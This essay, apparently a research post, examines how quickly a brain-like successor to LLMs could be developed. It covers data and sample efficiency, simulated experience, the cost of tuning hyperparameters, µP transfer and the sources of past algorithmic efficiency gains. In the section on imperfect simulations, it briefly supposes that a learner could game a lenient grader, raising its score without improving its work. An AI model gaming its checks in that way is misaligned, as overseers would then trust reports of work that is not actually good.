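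The start-up Q Labs got further with a similar approach. In its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a group of networks with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. Later work in the same setting raised this tenfold improvement to nearly 13-fold. These are large gains for a year's work, but a 13-fold improvement would only narrow a 75,000-fold gap to nearly 6,000-fold. The experiments also measured mainly how well small models predict text, so they provide little evidence about whether the models would learn to reason like a person.

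Changing what the network practises can also help. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which learn by restoring damaged text, handle repeated training data much better than models that predict the next word. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on moving grid patterns with no language in them. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared the model better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Some of what an LLM learns from text seems to be a general ability to spot rules, which a successor could practise on data that a program generates for free.

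The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limits training text to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models, which were allowed about ten passes through their text. In the larger track, the winner on language tasks was a diffusion model that scored 58.4, but the organisers' own models, based on the previous year's winner, reached 63.0. In the smaller track, the winner beat the organisers' models by 58.3 to 57.3. Using more compute did not reliably help in either track. Training on plain text worked better than letting a model practise with a larger one as its teacher.

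Some entrants matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on a grammar test. But the organisers had to train the models further on many of the other tasks, because models trained on so little data could not reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier research suggests that this ability appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded that models in the first contest learned robust grammar from a human amount of text, but not in a plausibly human way. The fourth contest kept both word limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

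### Learning without a stock of human text

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI not to need large text collections. One of his examples in *Foom & Doom 1* is Nicaraguan Sign Language. In the 1980s, deaf children in Nicaragua met as a group for the first time. They had hearing parents and had probably invented their own gestures at home, and together they created a new language with its own grammar. Byrnes notes that an LLM trained without any grammatical language would never start producing it.

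Byrnes's other example is AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. It started from random moves, with no human games to copy. Byrnes thinks a successor would find it similarly hard to reach human level, but could then keep improving because its abilities would never have depended on human examples.

The two examples support different parts of his claim. The children didn't need an existing body of language to learn from, but they had years of experience and each other's company. AlphaZero learned without people, but it took about 40 million games. A person playing nonstop at an hour per game would need more than 4,500 years to play that many. The successor Byrnes describes would have to learn without people, as AlphaZero did, but from as little experience as a child needs.

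Some programs come close to that in video games. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of how a game behaves and uses it to plan ahead. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15, but it scored about 100 points on *Private Eye*, where people score around 70,000. It does worst where rewards are rare and systematic exploration is needed. Such programs need less real experience because they do more computation on each moment of it, including playing imagined games. Byrnes would count the imagined games when comparing a program with a person, but they still reduce the amount of real data a developer needs.

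A successor could still learn by reading. Byrnes expects it to learn from people as a student does, by working out what they mean and asking when something makes no sense. If it needed only 200 million words, a collection of 40 trillion tokens would hold about 200,000 times that amount. The supply of text would then not be an obstacle, and the successor's developers would have to worry about other kinds of experience.

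### Simulated and real experience

In Go, a computer can work out the exact result of any move almost instantly. Video games are nearly as convenient. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, played the equivalent of about 13,300 years in 44 days, roughly 110,000 times real speed, by running many games at once. A learner that could get all its experience from a simulation at 1,000 times real speed would go through 30 years in

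30 × 365 days ÷ 1,000 ≈ 11 days

A physical experiment that takes a month would still take a month. If 18 months of those 30 years, or 5%, were spent waiting for events in the real world, the other 28.5 years would shrink to about ten days, but the total would still be a little over 18 months. Running experiments in parallel helps only when they don't depend on each other's results. Researchers can finish twelve one-month experiments in a month if they can plan them all in advance, but they need a year if each result determines what to try next.

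Byrnes's estimate that a successor could grow from "birth" to adult level in a couple of weeks depends on whether it can take in its data fast enough. He assumes it would learn more than 100 times faster than a person, through faster chips, parallel experience and less wasted time. At 100 times human speed, 20 years of learning would take 73 days, and finishing in two weeks would require about 520 times. Such speeds seem possible for books, recorded video, mathematics and software. Conversation with people would be far too slow, though a successor could probably practise on LLMs, which earlier researchers did not have.

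Most work has no simulator as good as Go's. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that companies lack the right data for most tasks and can't generate it in a data centre. For example, there is plenty of writing about how to raise money for a start-up, but hardly any record of the steps that made investors say yes. Reed compares training on such material to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. Even a more sample-efficient method would need some samples to learn from. A simulation of a market would also have to include what customers want, which they may not know until someone offers them a product.

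A learner can also pick up the wrong behaviour from an imperfect simulation. Reed cites a test in which the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI-written fixes that an automatic grader accepted. A learner that practised against that grader could keep raising its score without improving its work.

Yet people often start jobs for which they have no data, and learn from a few months of practice and some advice. Reed shows that a successor couldn't learn everything before its release, but its sample efficiency would determine how long it took to learn the rest. Copies could help, since 10,000 of them working for a month, each at a different company, would collect over 800 years of experience. LLM developers can combine such records in a single training run, but nobody knows whether a brain-like system could merge what its copies had learned. If it couldn't, each copy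 would have to learn much of what the others already knew for itself.

The data a successor would need for robotics depends on how quickly it learns. Patel says that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended work. A successor that learned as quickly as a person would need only a few robots, while one that learned like today's systems would need large fleets or much better simulators.

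### What the makers of training environments supply

An industry now earns billions of dollars a year by supplying AI companies with training material. Patel describes job ads that ask people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and lawyers to write realistic securities filings. For each skill, hundreds of experts may write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. Patel credits this data with most of the recent progress in LLMs.

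Other companies build training environments, which are programs that set a task, carry out the learner's actions and score the result. Reed cites one of these companies, Mechanize, which describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to correct one failure observed in a leading model. At that rate, 10,000 environments would take one engineer about 200 years, so a successor's developers would save a lot of work if they could reuse existing ones.

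A learner doesn't have to be an LLM to train in an environment, but most environments assume it can already read instructions and use a computer. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that works, so the learner must succeed occasionally. A program with random initial weights would almost never repair a piece of software by accident, and would learn nothing from thousands of attempts. Existing environments could therefore be useful late in a successor's training but not at the beginning. Even then, many of them would address weaknesses peculiar to LLMs.

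Expert answers are easier to reuse if the successor can learn by reading. It could study them like a textbook, though it might need only a few where an LLM needs thousands. Developers would probably have to build something new for early learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, investors Huang and Lin say David Silver's company plans to build an agent that learns from its own actions "in a world built to teach it". They do not describe that world, and building it may be one of the company's larger jobs.

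### Whether developers would mix in human examples

Greenblatt doubts that developers would leave out human examples. In his comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that almost any learning method can be combined with imitation learning, in which a system learns to reproduce what people wrote or did. Even if the brain makes little use of imitation, a brain-like program would probably do better with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training on the best human data. Developers would want those results sooner, so weaker but useful systems would appear before the full method worked. This would also make takeoff more gradual.

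Byrnes thinks imitation would hold the learner back. An LLM trained on what Bob says in a certain situation becomes more likely to say the same thing in that situation. Alice, a thoughtful person, might instead ask Bob what he means. Byrnes expects that a reflex to repeat Bob would make her understand less. He doesn't object to her predicting what Bob will say, which is useful knowledge about Bob. But he expects a system that relies partly on imitation to be no better than an LLM, and probably worse.

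Greenblatt answers that people do learn by imitation, and that it makes no difference if Byrnes prefers to call it prediction. The important question is whether developers can find some way to benefit from human data. They wouldn't have to add it in the crude form that Byrnes describes.

Game-playing programs give each of them some support. AlphaStar imitated 971,000 human games before it played against itself, and Greenblatt notes that Go and chess programs got fairly close to the best players with help from human games and rules of thumb. Dreamer 4, a program that learns to predict what will happen in the video game Minecraft, used 2,500 hours of recorded human play and then practised inside its own predictions. It was the first to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training, and it did much better than imitation-based programs that used 100 times as much data. Human recordings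 clearly helped a system that wasn't an LLM, as Greenblatt would expect, but it got more out of them by learning how the game worked than others did by copying the players.

Silver's company plans to do without human data, but other groups could choose differently, and someone would very likely try mixing human data with other data once the basic method was public. Greenblatt's early systems would still need customers. LLMs already do well at most things that imitation can teach, so people would have little reason to use a half-finished successor unless it was better than LLMs at something.

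## The cost of hyperparameter tuning

Even with enough chips and data, the developers of a successor would have to choose its settings before training it, with no earlier models to copy them from. These settings include the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples the program averages over before it updates the weights. They also include the model's shape, which is the number of layers (depth) and the number of units in each layer (width), and its initialisation, which sets the size of its random starting weights. In reinforcement learning, developers also decide how large each reward is and how much a distant reward counts compared with an immediate one.

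*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned eight settings for AdamW, the usual optimiser for LLMs. An optimiser is the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the weights. The eight settings include the learning rate, the batch size, the strength of weight decay and the length of the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises.

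How long tuning takes depends heavily on how much compute a single run needs. Eight settings with three possible values each make 3<sup>8</sup> = 6,561 combinations. If one run takes two weeks on one chip, a developer with 1,000 chips can test 1,000 combinations at a time and finish in seven rounds, or 14 weeks. If one run needs all 1,000 chips for two weeks, the same search takes 13,122 weeks, or about 250 years.

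### Searching without trying everything

In practice, developers test only a small sample of the combinations. In random search, they pick combinations by chance and keep the best. After 60 random trials, the probability of having tried at least one of the best 5% is

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95%

Sixty two-week runs finish in two weeks if each has its own chip, but take about 2.3 years if each needs all 1,000 chips, because they must run one after another. Sixty runs of random search are enough only if good settings are fairly common. If just one combination in 1,000 is good enough, it takes about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of finding one.

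In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues gave each of 13 kinds of component in an LLM its own settings and found it hard to choose search ranges. Some components could tolerate learning rates hundreds of times higher than others. With wide ranges every run could fail, while narrow ranges could exclude the best values.

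Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. It also struggled, because performance collapsed suddenly at certain settings and the usual statistical models are suited to gradual changes. The team did better by making random changes close to the best settings found so far. A model with one shared value for each setting had to train 2.3 times as long to match a 50-million-parameter model tuned this way.

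Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time. With three values for each of eight settings, a full pass takes 17 runs: one to start with and two alternatives for each setting. They repeated the passes until no change improved the result. This method can miss improvements that require changing two settings together, but they learned from it which settings mattered. For AdamW, only four needed retuning as the model or the amount of data grew, so trying every combination would take 81 runs instead of 6,561. The developers of a successor would have to find out which of its settings they could leave alone.

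### How poor tuning hides good ideas

A wrong learning rate can make a good method fail. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained simple image-recognition networks with widths from 256 to 8,192 units. The best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten across that range. At the rate that suited the narrowest network, the widest performed very badly or did not train at all.

Smaller tuning mistakes matter too, because error falls slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, reducing error by 2% takes about 40% more compute. A slightly wrong setting can therefore easily cancel out the advantage of a better method.

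Uneven tuning can also make a new method look better than it is. Many papers have claimed that new optimisers train LLMs 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimisers, all carefully tuned, on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Several of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a small model, changing the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. None of the other optimisers was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the best ones' speedup fell to 1.1 times on the largest models. Using identical settings for every optimiser would also have been unfair, because Lion, one of the ten, works best with about six times as much weight decay as AdamW.

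Qiu and colleagues replied that the shrinking advantage might come from poor tuning of the larger models. When they adjusted the settings correctly for model size, three of the new optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustment, the advantage quickly disappeared. The two teams' experiments differed in several ways, including the amount of data per parameter, so it isn't clear which figure is more accurate for large models.

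This problem had come up before. A newer optimiser called LAMB had looked better than Adam, the method AdamW is based on, until *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam and beat LAMB's results.

A successor would more likely suffer from the opposite bias, because its first users would barely know how to tune it and would compare it with LLMs that had been tuned for years. Something similar happened with deep, narrow language models. An influential 2020 study suggested that a model's width, in units, should be about 100 times its depth, in layers. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that deeper models had done worse partly because their settings were wrong for their depth. With better settings, models only ten times as wide as they were deep came close to the best results.

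### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Tuning a small model and using the same settings for a large one would take far less compute. Yang and colleagues made this possible with the maximal update parametrization (µP), a set of rules for adjusting settings as a network gets wider.

A unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all n units in the layer below. When training adjusts the weights, many of the changes push this sum in the same direction, so their total effect grows with n. If a developer doubles the width and keeps the learning rate the same, each step changes the unit's output about twice as much, and training may become unstable. Lowering the rate everywhere causes a different problem in the embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each word. It doesn't add up signals from n units, so it would now learn too slowly. µP therefore treats them differently.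 For Adam, the rules are

hidden-layer learning rate = base rate × (base width ÷ n)

embedding learning rate = base rate

Other rules cover the initial weights and the output layer. Yang and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. They ran a random search on a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then divided the hidden-layer learning rate by 16 for the large one. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model performed better than the published model of the same size and about as well as one twice as large, although its training also used more precise arithmetic, which may have helped.

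µP was designed for changes in width, and later work extended it. Dey and colleagues carried settings from 2 layers to 128. Mlodozeniec and colleagues added rules for batch size and length of training. If training lasts four times as long with the same batch size, for example, their rule halves the learning rate. They transferred settings from their 50-million-parameter model to a run with about 600 times as much compute and did not retune them. Separate settings for each component still helped, but the speed-up fell from 2.3 times to 1.32.

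In the example with 1,000 chips, a trial with a 600th of the compute would take about 34 minutes instead of two weeks. Sixty trials would take less than a day and a half, compared with 2.3 years at full size.

The rules still don't cover every LLM. In image-recognition tests, *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found that µP worked well across widths but not for a much deeper network. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) calls reliable transfer an open problem for large mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of their many sub-networks.

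Developers can instead tune several small models, fit a curve to their best settings and extend the curve to larger models. According to *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), researchers have not tested well enough how far such curves hold. Wen and colleagues fitted one to models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, and the settings it predicted for a model of 1.2 billion were nearly the best. That is encouraging, but the gap in size between frontier models and the small models used to tune them is much larger.

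### Whether the rules would work for a new kind of learner

The theory behind µP makes several assumptions that are false even for LLMs. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) lists three. The theory assumes the network is very wide compared with the number of training steps, but real runs have far more steps than units of width. It assumes weight changes line up fully with the signals passing through the network, but they never do. It also assumes a fixed amount of data, while developers normally use more data for larger models.

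µP works anyway, and researchers have offered different explanations. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that µP makes to a standard LLM, and found that nearly all the benefit came from the higher learning rate in the embedding layer. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found that the assumption about alignment holds only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay keeps networks of different widths learning at similar rates, provided developers adjust it in the right way. Both explanations depend on features that a successor might not have. A robot controller that learned from video would have no word embeddings, for example, and a brain-like system might not use weight decay.

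Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out when tuning a small model saves compute. Suppose that as the width n grows, the network's error approaches its limit in proportion to n<sup>−a</sup>, and the best settings approach theirs in proportion to n<sup>−b</sup>. Transfer beats tuning the large model directly only if

b > a ÷ 2

Tuning small networks to find settings for larger ones works only if the best settings stabilise quickly enough, while larger networks are still improving. LLMs seem to meet this condition, but whether it holds depends on the data, the optimiser and the design of the network. In one artificial task, the best learning rate stayed almost the same up to a width of 8,192 and then changed abruptly, so tuning only smaller networks would have given the wrong rate for larger ones.

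Brain-inspired methods provide a first test outside ordinary deep learning. Most neural networks learn by backpropagation, which traces the error back from the output through every layer. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and each weight changes using only signals from neighbouring units. The network first adjusts its activity to reduce the prediction errors and then adjusts its weights. Developers have to choose a learning rate for each stage.

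*Local Loss Optimization in the Infinite Width* (2024) looked for stable scaling rules for predictive coding and a related method. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, then adapted µP's rules for depth and trained predictive-coding networks with up to 128 layers. The method's two learning rates carried over from small networks to large ones. But the tasks were simple ones, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the networks' activity became harder to settle as they got wider and deeper and as training went on, a problem backpropagation doesn't have. So researchers can sometimes adapt the rules to a different kind of learner within a few years, but nobody has shown that the adapted rules work for networks close to the size of an LLM.

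Small trials also don't help if a small model can't show the ability developers care about. Byrnes expects a brain-like method to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. If he is right, its developers might have little to measure in small versions and would have to tune more of it at full size.

Several proposed successors, including Silver's, depend on reinforcement learning, which makes tuning harder. The learner's actions determine what it experiences next, so a little early luck can affect the whole run. Two runs with identical settings can end with quite different scores because they used different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's chance choices. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one group of settings is truly 5 points better than another, a developer who tries each once will see the worse one win more than a third of the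 time. To make the 5-point difference twice its standard error, the developer would need 32 runs of each. Rules for network size also don't cover how large the rewards should be, so developers would have to tune those separately.

### A mistake that lasted two years

The best-known tuning mistake in LLMs concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow equally, so 100 times the compute should go to a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the data. They called their model Chinchilla. Their rule works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens, seven times as many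 as its text collection contained.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes what later researchers found wrong with the 2020 study. The study used small models and did not count the parameters in their embedding layers, which make up a large share of a small model. It also used the same length of warm-up for every run, which was too long for the short ones. The two rules are almost equally efficient in the range that Kaplan's team tested, but the difference grows at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the mistake had made training about 3.7 times as efficient by 2023.

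In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, Byrnes suggests two reasons for the delay. The mistake may not have mattered much until training runs became huge, and the experiments that exposed it were expensive because they included many large runs. The two rules are similar at small scale, which supports both explanations. A cheap test could hardly have revealed the problem, and developers had little reason to pay for an expensive one until they were spending a lot on training.

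Byrnes considers this the only major exception and says LLM developers have otherwise always used roughly the best settings. The GPT-3 recipe is some evidence against that, since researchers kept using it for small models even though a different learning rate could double training speed. Leading companies may have tuned their own models better. But if careful researchers can overlook the most important setting in a well-known recipe for years, the first users of a new method will probably make mistakes of that size.

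Byrnes also expects a successor to need so little compute that its developers could test ideas much faster than LLM developers can. In that case, a mistake like the one in 2020 should not last long, because many groups could afford the runs that would expose it. But if the first version needs a large cluster, only a few companies could check for such mistakes, and each would have to risk a lot of money to test a rule that seemed to work.

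### What tuning would cost a successor

The table compares the cost of tuning three sizes of successor, based on the earlier estimate of about $260,000 for 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The last column assumes that settings carry over from runs with 1/600 of the compute, as they did for Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

| Successor | One full run | All 6,561 combinations | 60 full-size trials | 60 small trials |
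|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate (2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP) | $17,000 | $114 million | $1 million | $1,700 |
| Greenblatt's human lifetime (3 × 10<sup>23</sup>) | $260,000 | $1.7 billion | $16 million | $26,000 |
| Greenblatt's crude first version (3 × 10<sup>26</sup>) | $260 million | $1.7 trillion | $16 billion | $26 million |

If Byrnes is right about compute, tuning would hardly slow a successor down, because its developers could afford dozens of full-size trials and would not need a theory of how hyperparameters transfer from small models to large ones. Transfer would matter much more for the crude first version. A start-up with a billion dollars could pay for 60 small trials and a full run, but only the richest companies could pay for 60 full-size trials. Reinforcement learning could make any of these searches many times more expensive if developers had to repeat each trial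 with different random seeds.

AI could take over much of the human work. Programs such as Optuna have chosen trial settings automatically for years. An AI agent could also write the code for the trials, choose sensible ranges and detect runs that failed because of a bug. Much of this is a few hours of software work, about as long as the tasks that METR found leading models could complete in May 2026. Agents might also help to work out new transfer rules. Qiu and colleagues needed only a few lines of mathematics for each optimiser, although they still had to test the results. But most of the material on tuning in an LLM's training data concerns networks like itself, so its first guesses for a very different learner could be poor.

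Agents would still have to wait for trials to finish. They could speed up tuning a great deal if chips are idle because people can design and interpret only four experiments a day. But if each trial fills the whole cluster for two weeks, agents could help only by choosing better trials or by learning the same thing from smaller ones.

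## Whether past efficiency gains came from a few ideas or from many small ones

Even with the best settings, a new method can waste most of the compute it uses, so its developers also have to improve the method itself. How long that takes could largely determine takeoff speed. Greenblatt's crude first version of a successor is about 1,000 times less efficient than the brain. Three tenfold improvements would close that gap, but it would take almost 700 improvements of 1% each.

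In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes an old disagreement about how soon efficiency gains run out. Some people (he loosely includes the AI researcher Paul Christiano) think that anyone working on a machine-learning problem soon gets close to the best efficiency the available data and hardware allow. Others think there are always many more improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together save orders of magnitude of compute. Byrnes generally expects an early ceiling, which is related to his expectation of a sudden takeoff. He looks to the history of LLMs for evidence, though he doesn't consider the analogy very strong.

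### Measuring an efficiency gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method needs to match it. If the old method takes 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to reach a certain error and the new one takes 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, the gain is 3.

The gain from a scale-dependent improvement changes with the amount of compute used. Suppose a new design needs a third as much compute as the old one in small training runs, but only a thirtieth as much in large ones. If a company adopts the new design and then trains larger and larger models, its efficiency gain over the old design will grow from threefold to thirtyfold, even if nobody has another new idea.

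Gains can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought's August 2026 article *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper on removing low-quality text from training data. Filtering helps in small runs, but the paper claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of how fast LLM training has improved. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with separate terms for parameters N and training data D. To represent better algorithms, they let each parameter and each piece of data count for more as the years passed:

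effective N = N × e<sup>a × years</sup>

effective D = D × e<sup>b × years</sup>

The best fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that adds up to a gain of about 22,000 times. Later papers often quote the same figure for 2012 to 2023. Companies also used about a million times more compute over the 2014 to 2023 period, so growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms.

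Ho and colleagues built a steady rate into their formula, so the steady halving doesn't show that the gains came from many people making small improvements. They also tried versions in which the slope of the scaling law changed over time, and these fitted the data almost as well. They therefore couldn't tell from the data whether the gains came from a stream of new ideas or from a few ideas that became more valuable as models grew.

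The researchers acknowledged that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They also suspected that some recent ideas would do little for small models, and they couldn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. They estimated that the transformer gave a gain of 7.2 times, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 46.

### Taking the gain apart

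Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models to find out which ideas had produced the gain. They began with ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. In an ablation, a researcher replaces one part of a modern system with an older version and measures how much more compute the system then needs.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer rule for turning a unit's input into its output | 1.17 |
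| Newer way of keeping track of word order | 1.44 |
| Newer way of keeping signals at a steady size | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

These gains did not multiply as expected. The team compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to a transformer, predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. For the four changes that separate an early transformer from a modern one, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33.

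Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a car. A modern car with the engine of a Model T might run even worse than a Model T did, because its other parts don't suit the engine. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each part contributed. Likewise, if a successor's developers published a hundred improvements that each saved 1% when tested alone, combining them might save far less than one would expect from the separate tests.

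The team then included estimates from other papers for three changes it had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these in brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the team compared how the two kinds of network improved with size. It trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. With C as the training compute, the error above the floor was

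LSTM: 39.7 × C<sup>−0.067</sup>

transformer: 86.2 × C<sup>−0.093</sup>

The transformer's error falls faster. Setting the two expressions equal shows how its advantage grows with the LSTM's compute:

compute-equivalent gain ∝ C<sup>1 − 0.067/0.093</sup> ≈ C<sup>0.28</sup>

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high error and 29 times as efficient at a lower error. A transformer with components from 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the smaller changes made since then gave about the same gain at every size tested.

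Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Replacing LSTMs with transformers produced a 352-fold gain, and switching to the Chinchilla rule produced a 3.7-fold gain. Everything else combined contributed only 2.6-fold. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms. On that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72%. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The difference might come from data, inaccurate slopes or many small ideas that the team did not include.

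The total is very uncertain, because GPT-3 had about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 estimate, discussed an earlier version for Epoch AI and objected that it extended the curves across five orders of magnitude. A test in the latest version changes the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured error at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. This moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every case, but this assumes that both curves stay straight far beyond the range anyone has tested.

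The LSTMs may also have had poor settings. Gundlach and colleagues found little published advice on scaling them and accept that thorough tuning at every size might have produced a better curve.

An earlier study with larger models reached a similar conclusion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports tests on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three changes that help at any size together made the model about 3.5 times as efficient, while published estimates for the transformer at large scale show gains of 10 to 50 times.

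These results suggest that measured progress can be steady without a steady supply of ideas. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing the design. The developer's models become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but they are always exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

The results partly fit Byrnes's view, since years of smaller changes to the transformer seem to have added little. But small changes could never have made an LSTM as efficient as a transformer. If the first successor to work were the equivalent of an LSTM, its developers might soon reach the limit of that design and still be far from the best possible one. Byrnes excludes paradigm shifts from his claim that progress soon reaches a ceiling, and the rate of small improvements can't be used to predict when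 the next big one will come.

### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Byrnes relied heavily on an earlier version of the same work when he sorted LLM progress into five categories. He has never trained an LLM and describes his numbers as rough impressions.

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Transformers, optimisers, mixture of experts | A large gain from the transformer, then about 10 times since 2018 |
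| Longer context windows | Storing less information about each earlier word | Very important, but he gives no number |
| Optimisations for a particular set-up | Faster programs for a given chip, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20 times over a hasty first version, with a ceiling |
| Better data | Expert answers, text written by larger models, filtering | Important, but he gives no overall number |
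| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture | Human feedback, long reasoning, images, tools | Important, but not measurable as saved compute |

His tenfold figure for the core algorithm combines factors of about 3 for mixture of experts, at most 1.5 for several small changes, and 2 for anything the studies missed. That is only about 30% a year since 2018.

Optimisations take a lot of work, but Byrnes argues that their gains can't keep multiplying. A program that reaches 40% of a chip's peak speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast on that chip, and numbers can't take up less than one bit each. He also thinks that people sometimes count these gains twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed, buys more, and finds that the larger cluster manages only 40%. If its engineers then get back to 60%, someone may record this as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. But the company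 has only returned to its old efficiency, and the compute figures already include the extra chips.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives an idea of how much improvement is still possible once a system is well optimised. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, software changes that did not reduce the number of FLOP made training only about 1.1 times as fast between 2024 and 2026. The contest started from a program that already included most of the known tricks, so this result is weak evidence of how much a new method could gain in its first years.

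AI agents have also had trouble finding improvements in the contest. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by two agents, which could change the optimiser and other settings but not the network. They cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR study in which an agent found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People continued to find improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. So people could still find small gains in a system that many had already worked on, but the agent was worse at finding them.

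Byrnes checked his breakdown against nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that trains a small chatbot. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while the original cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. That is a saving of about 600 times in seven years, which Byrnes suggests might divide as

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (better data) = 600

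He picked the last three numbers to fit the total, so the calculation shows only that his account is possible. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) later measured two of these factors in a similar setting. They paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years and trained each pair with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Byrnes's guesses of 8 and 5 were reasonably close.

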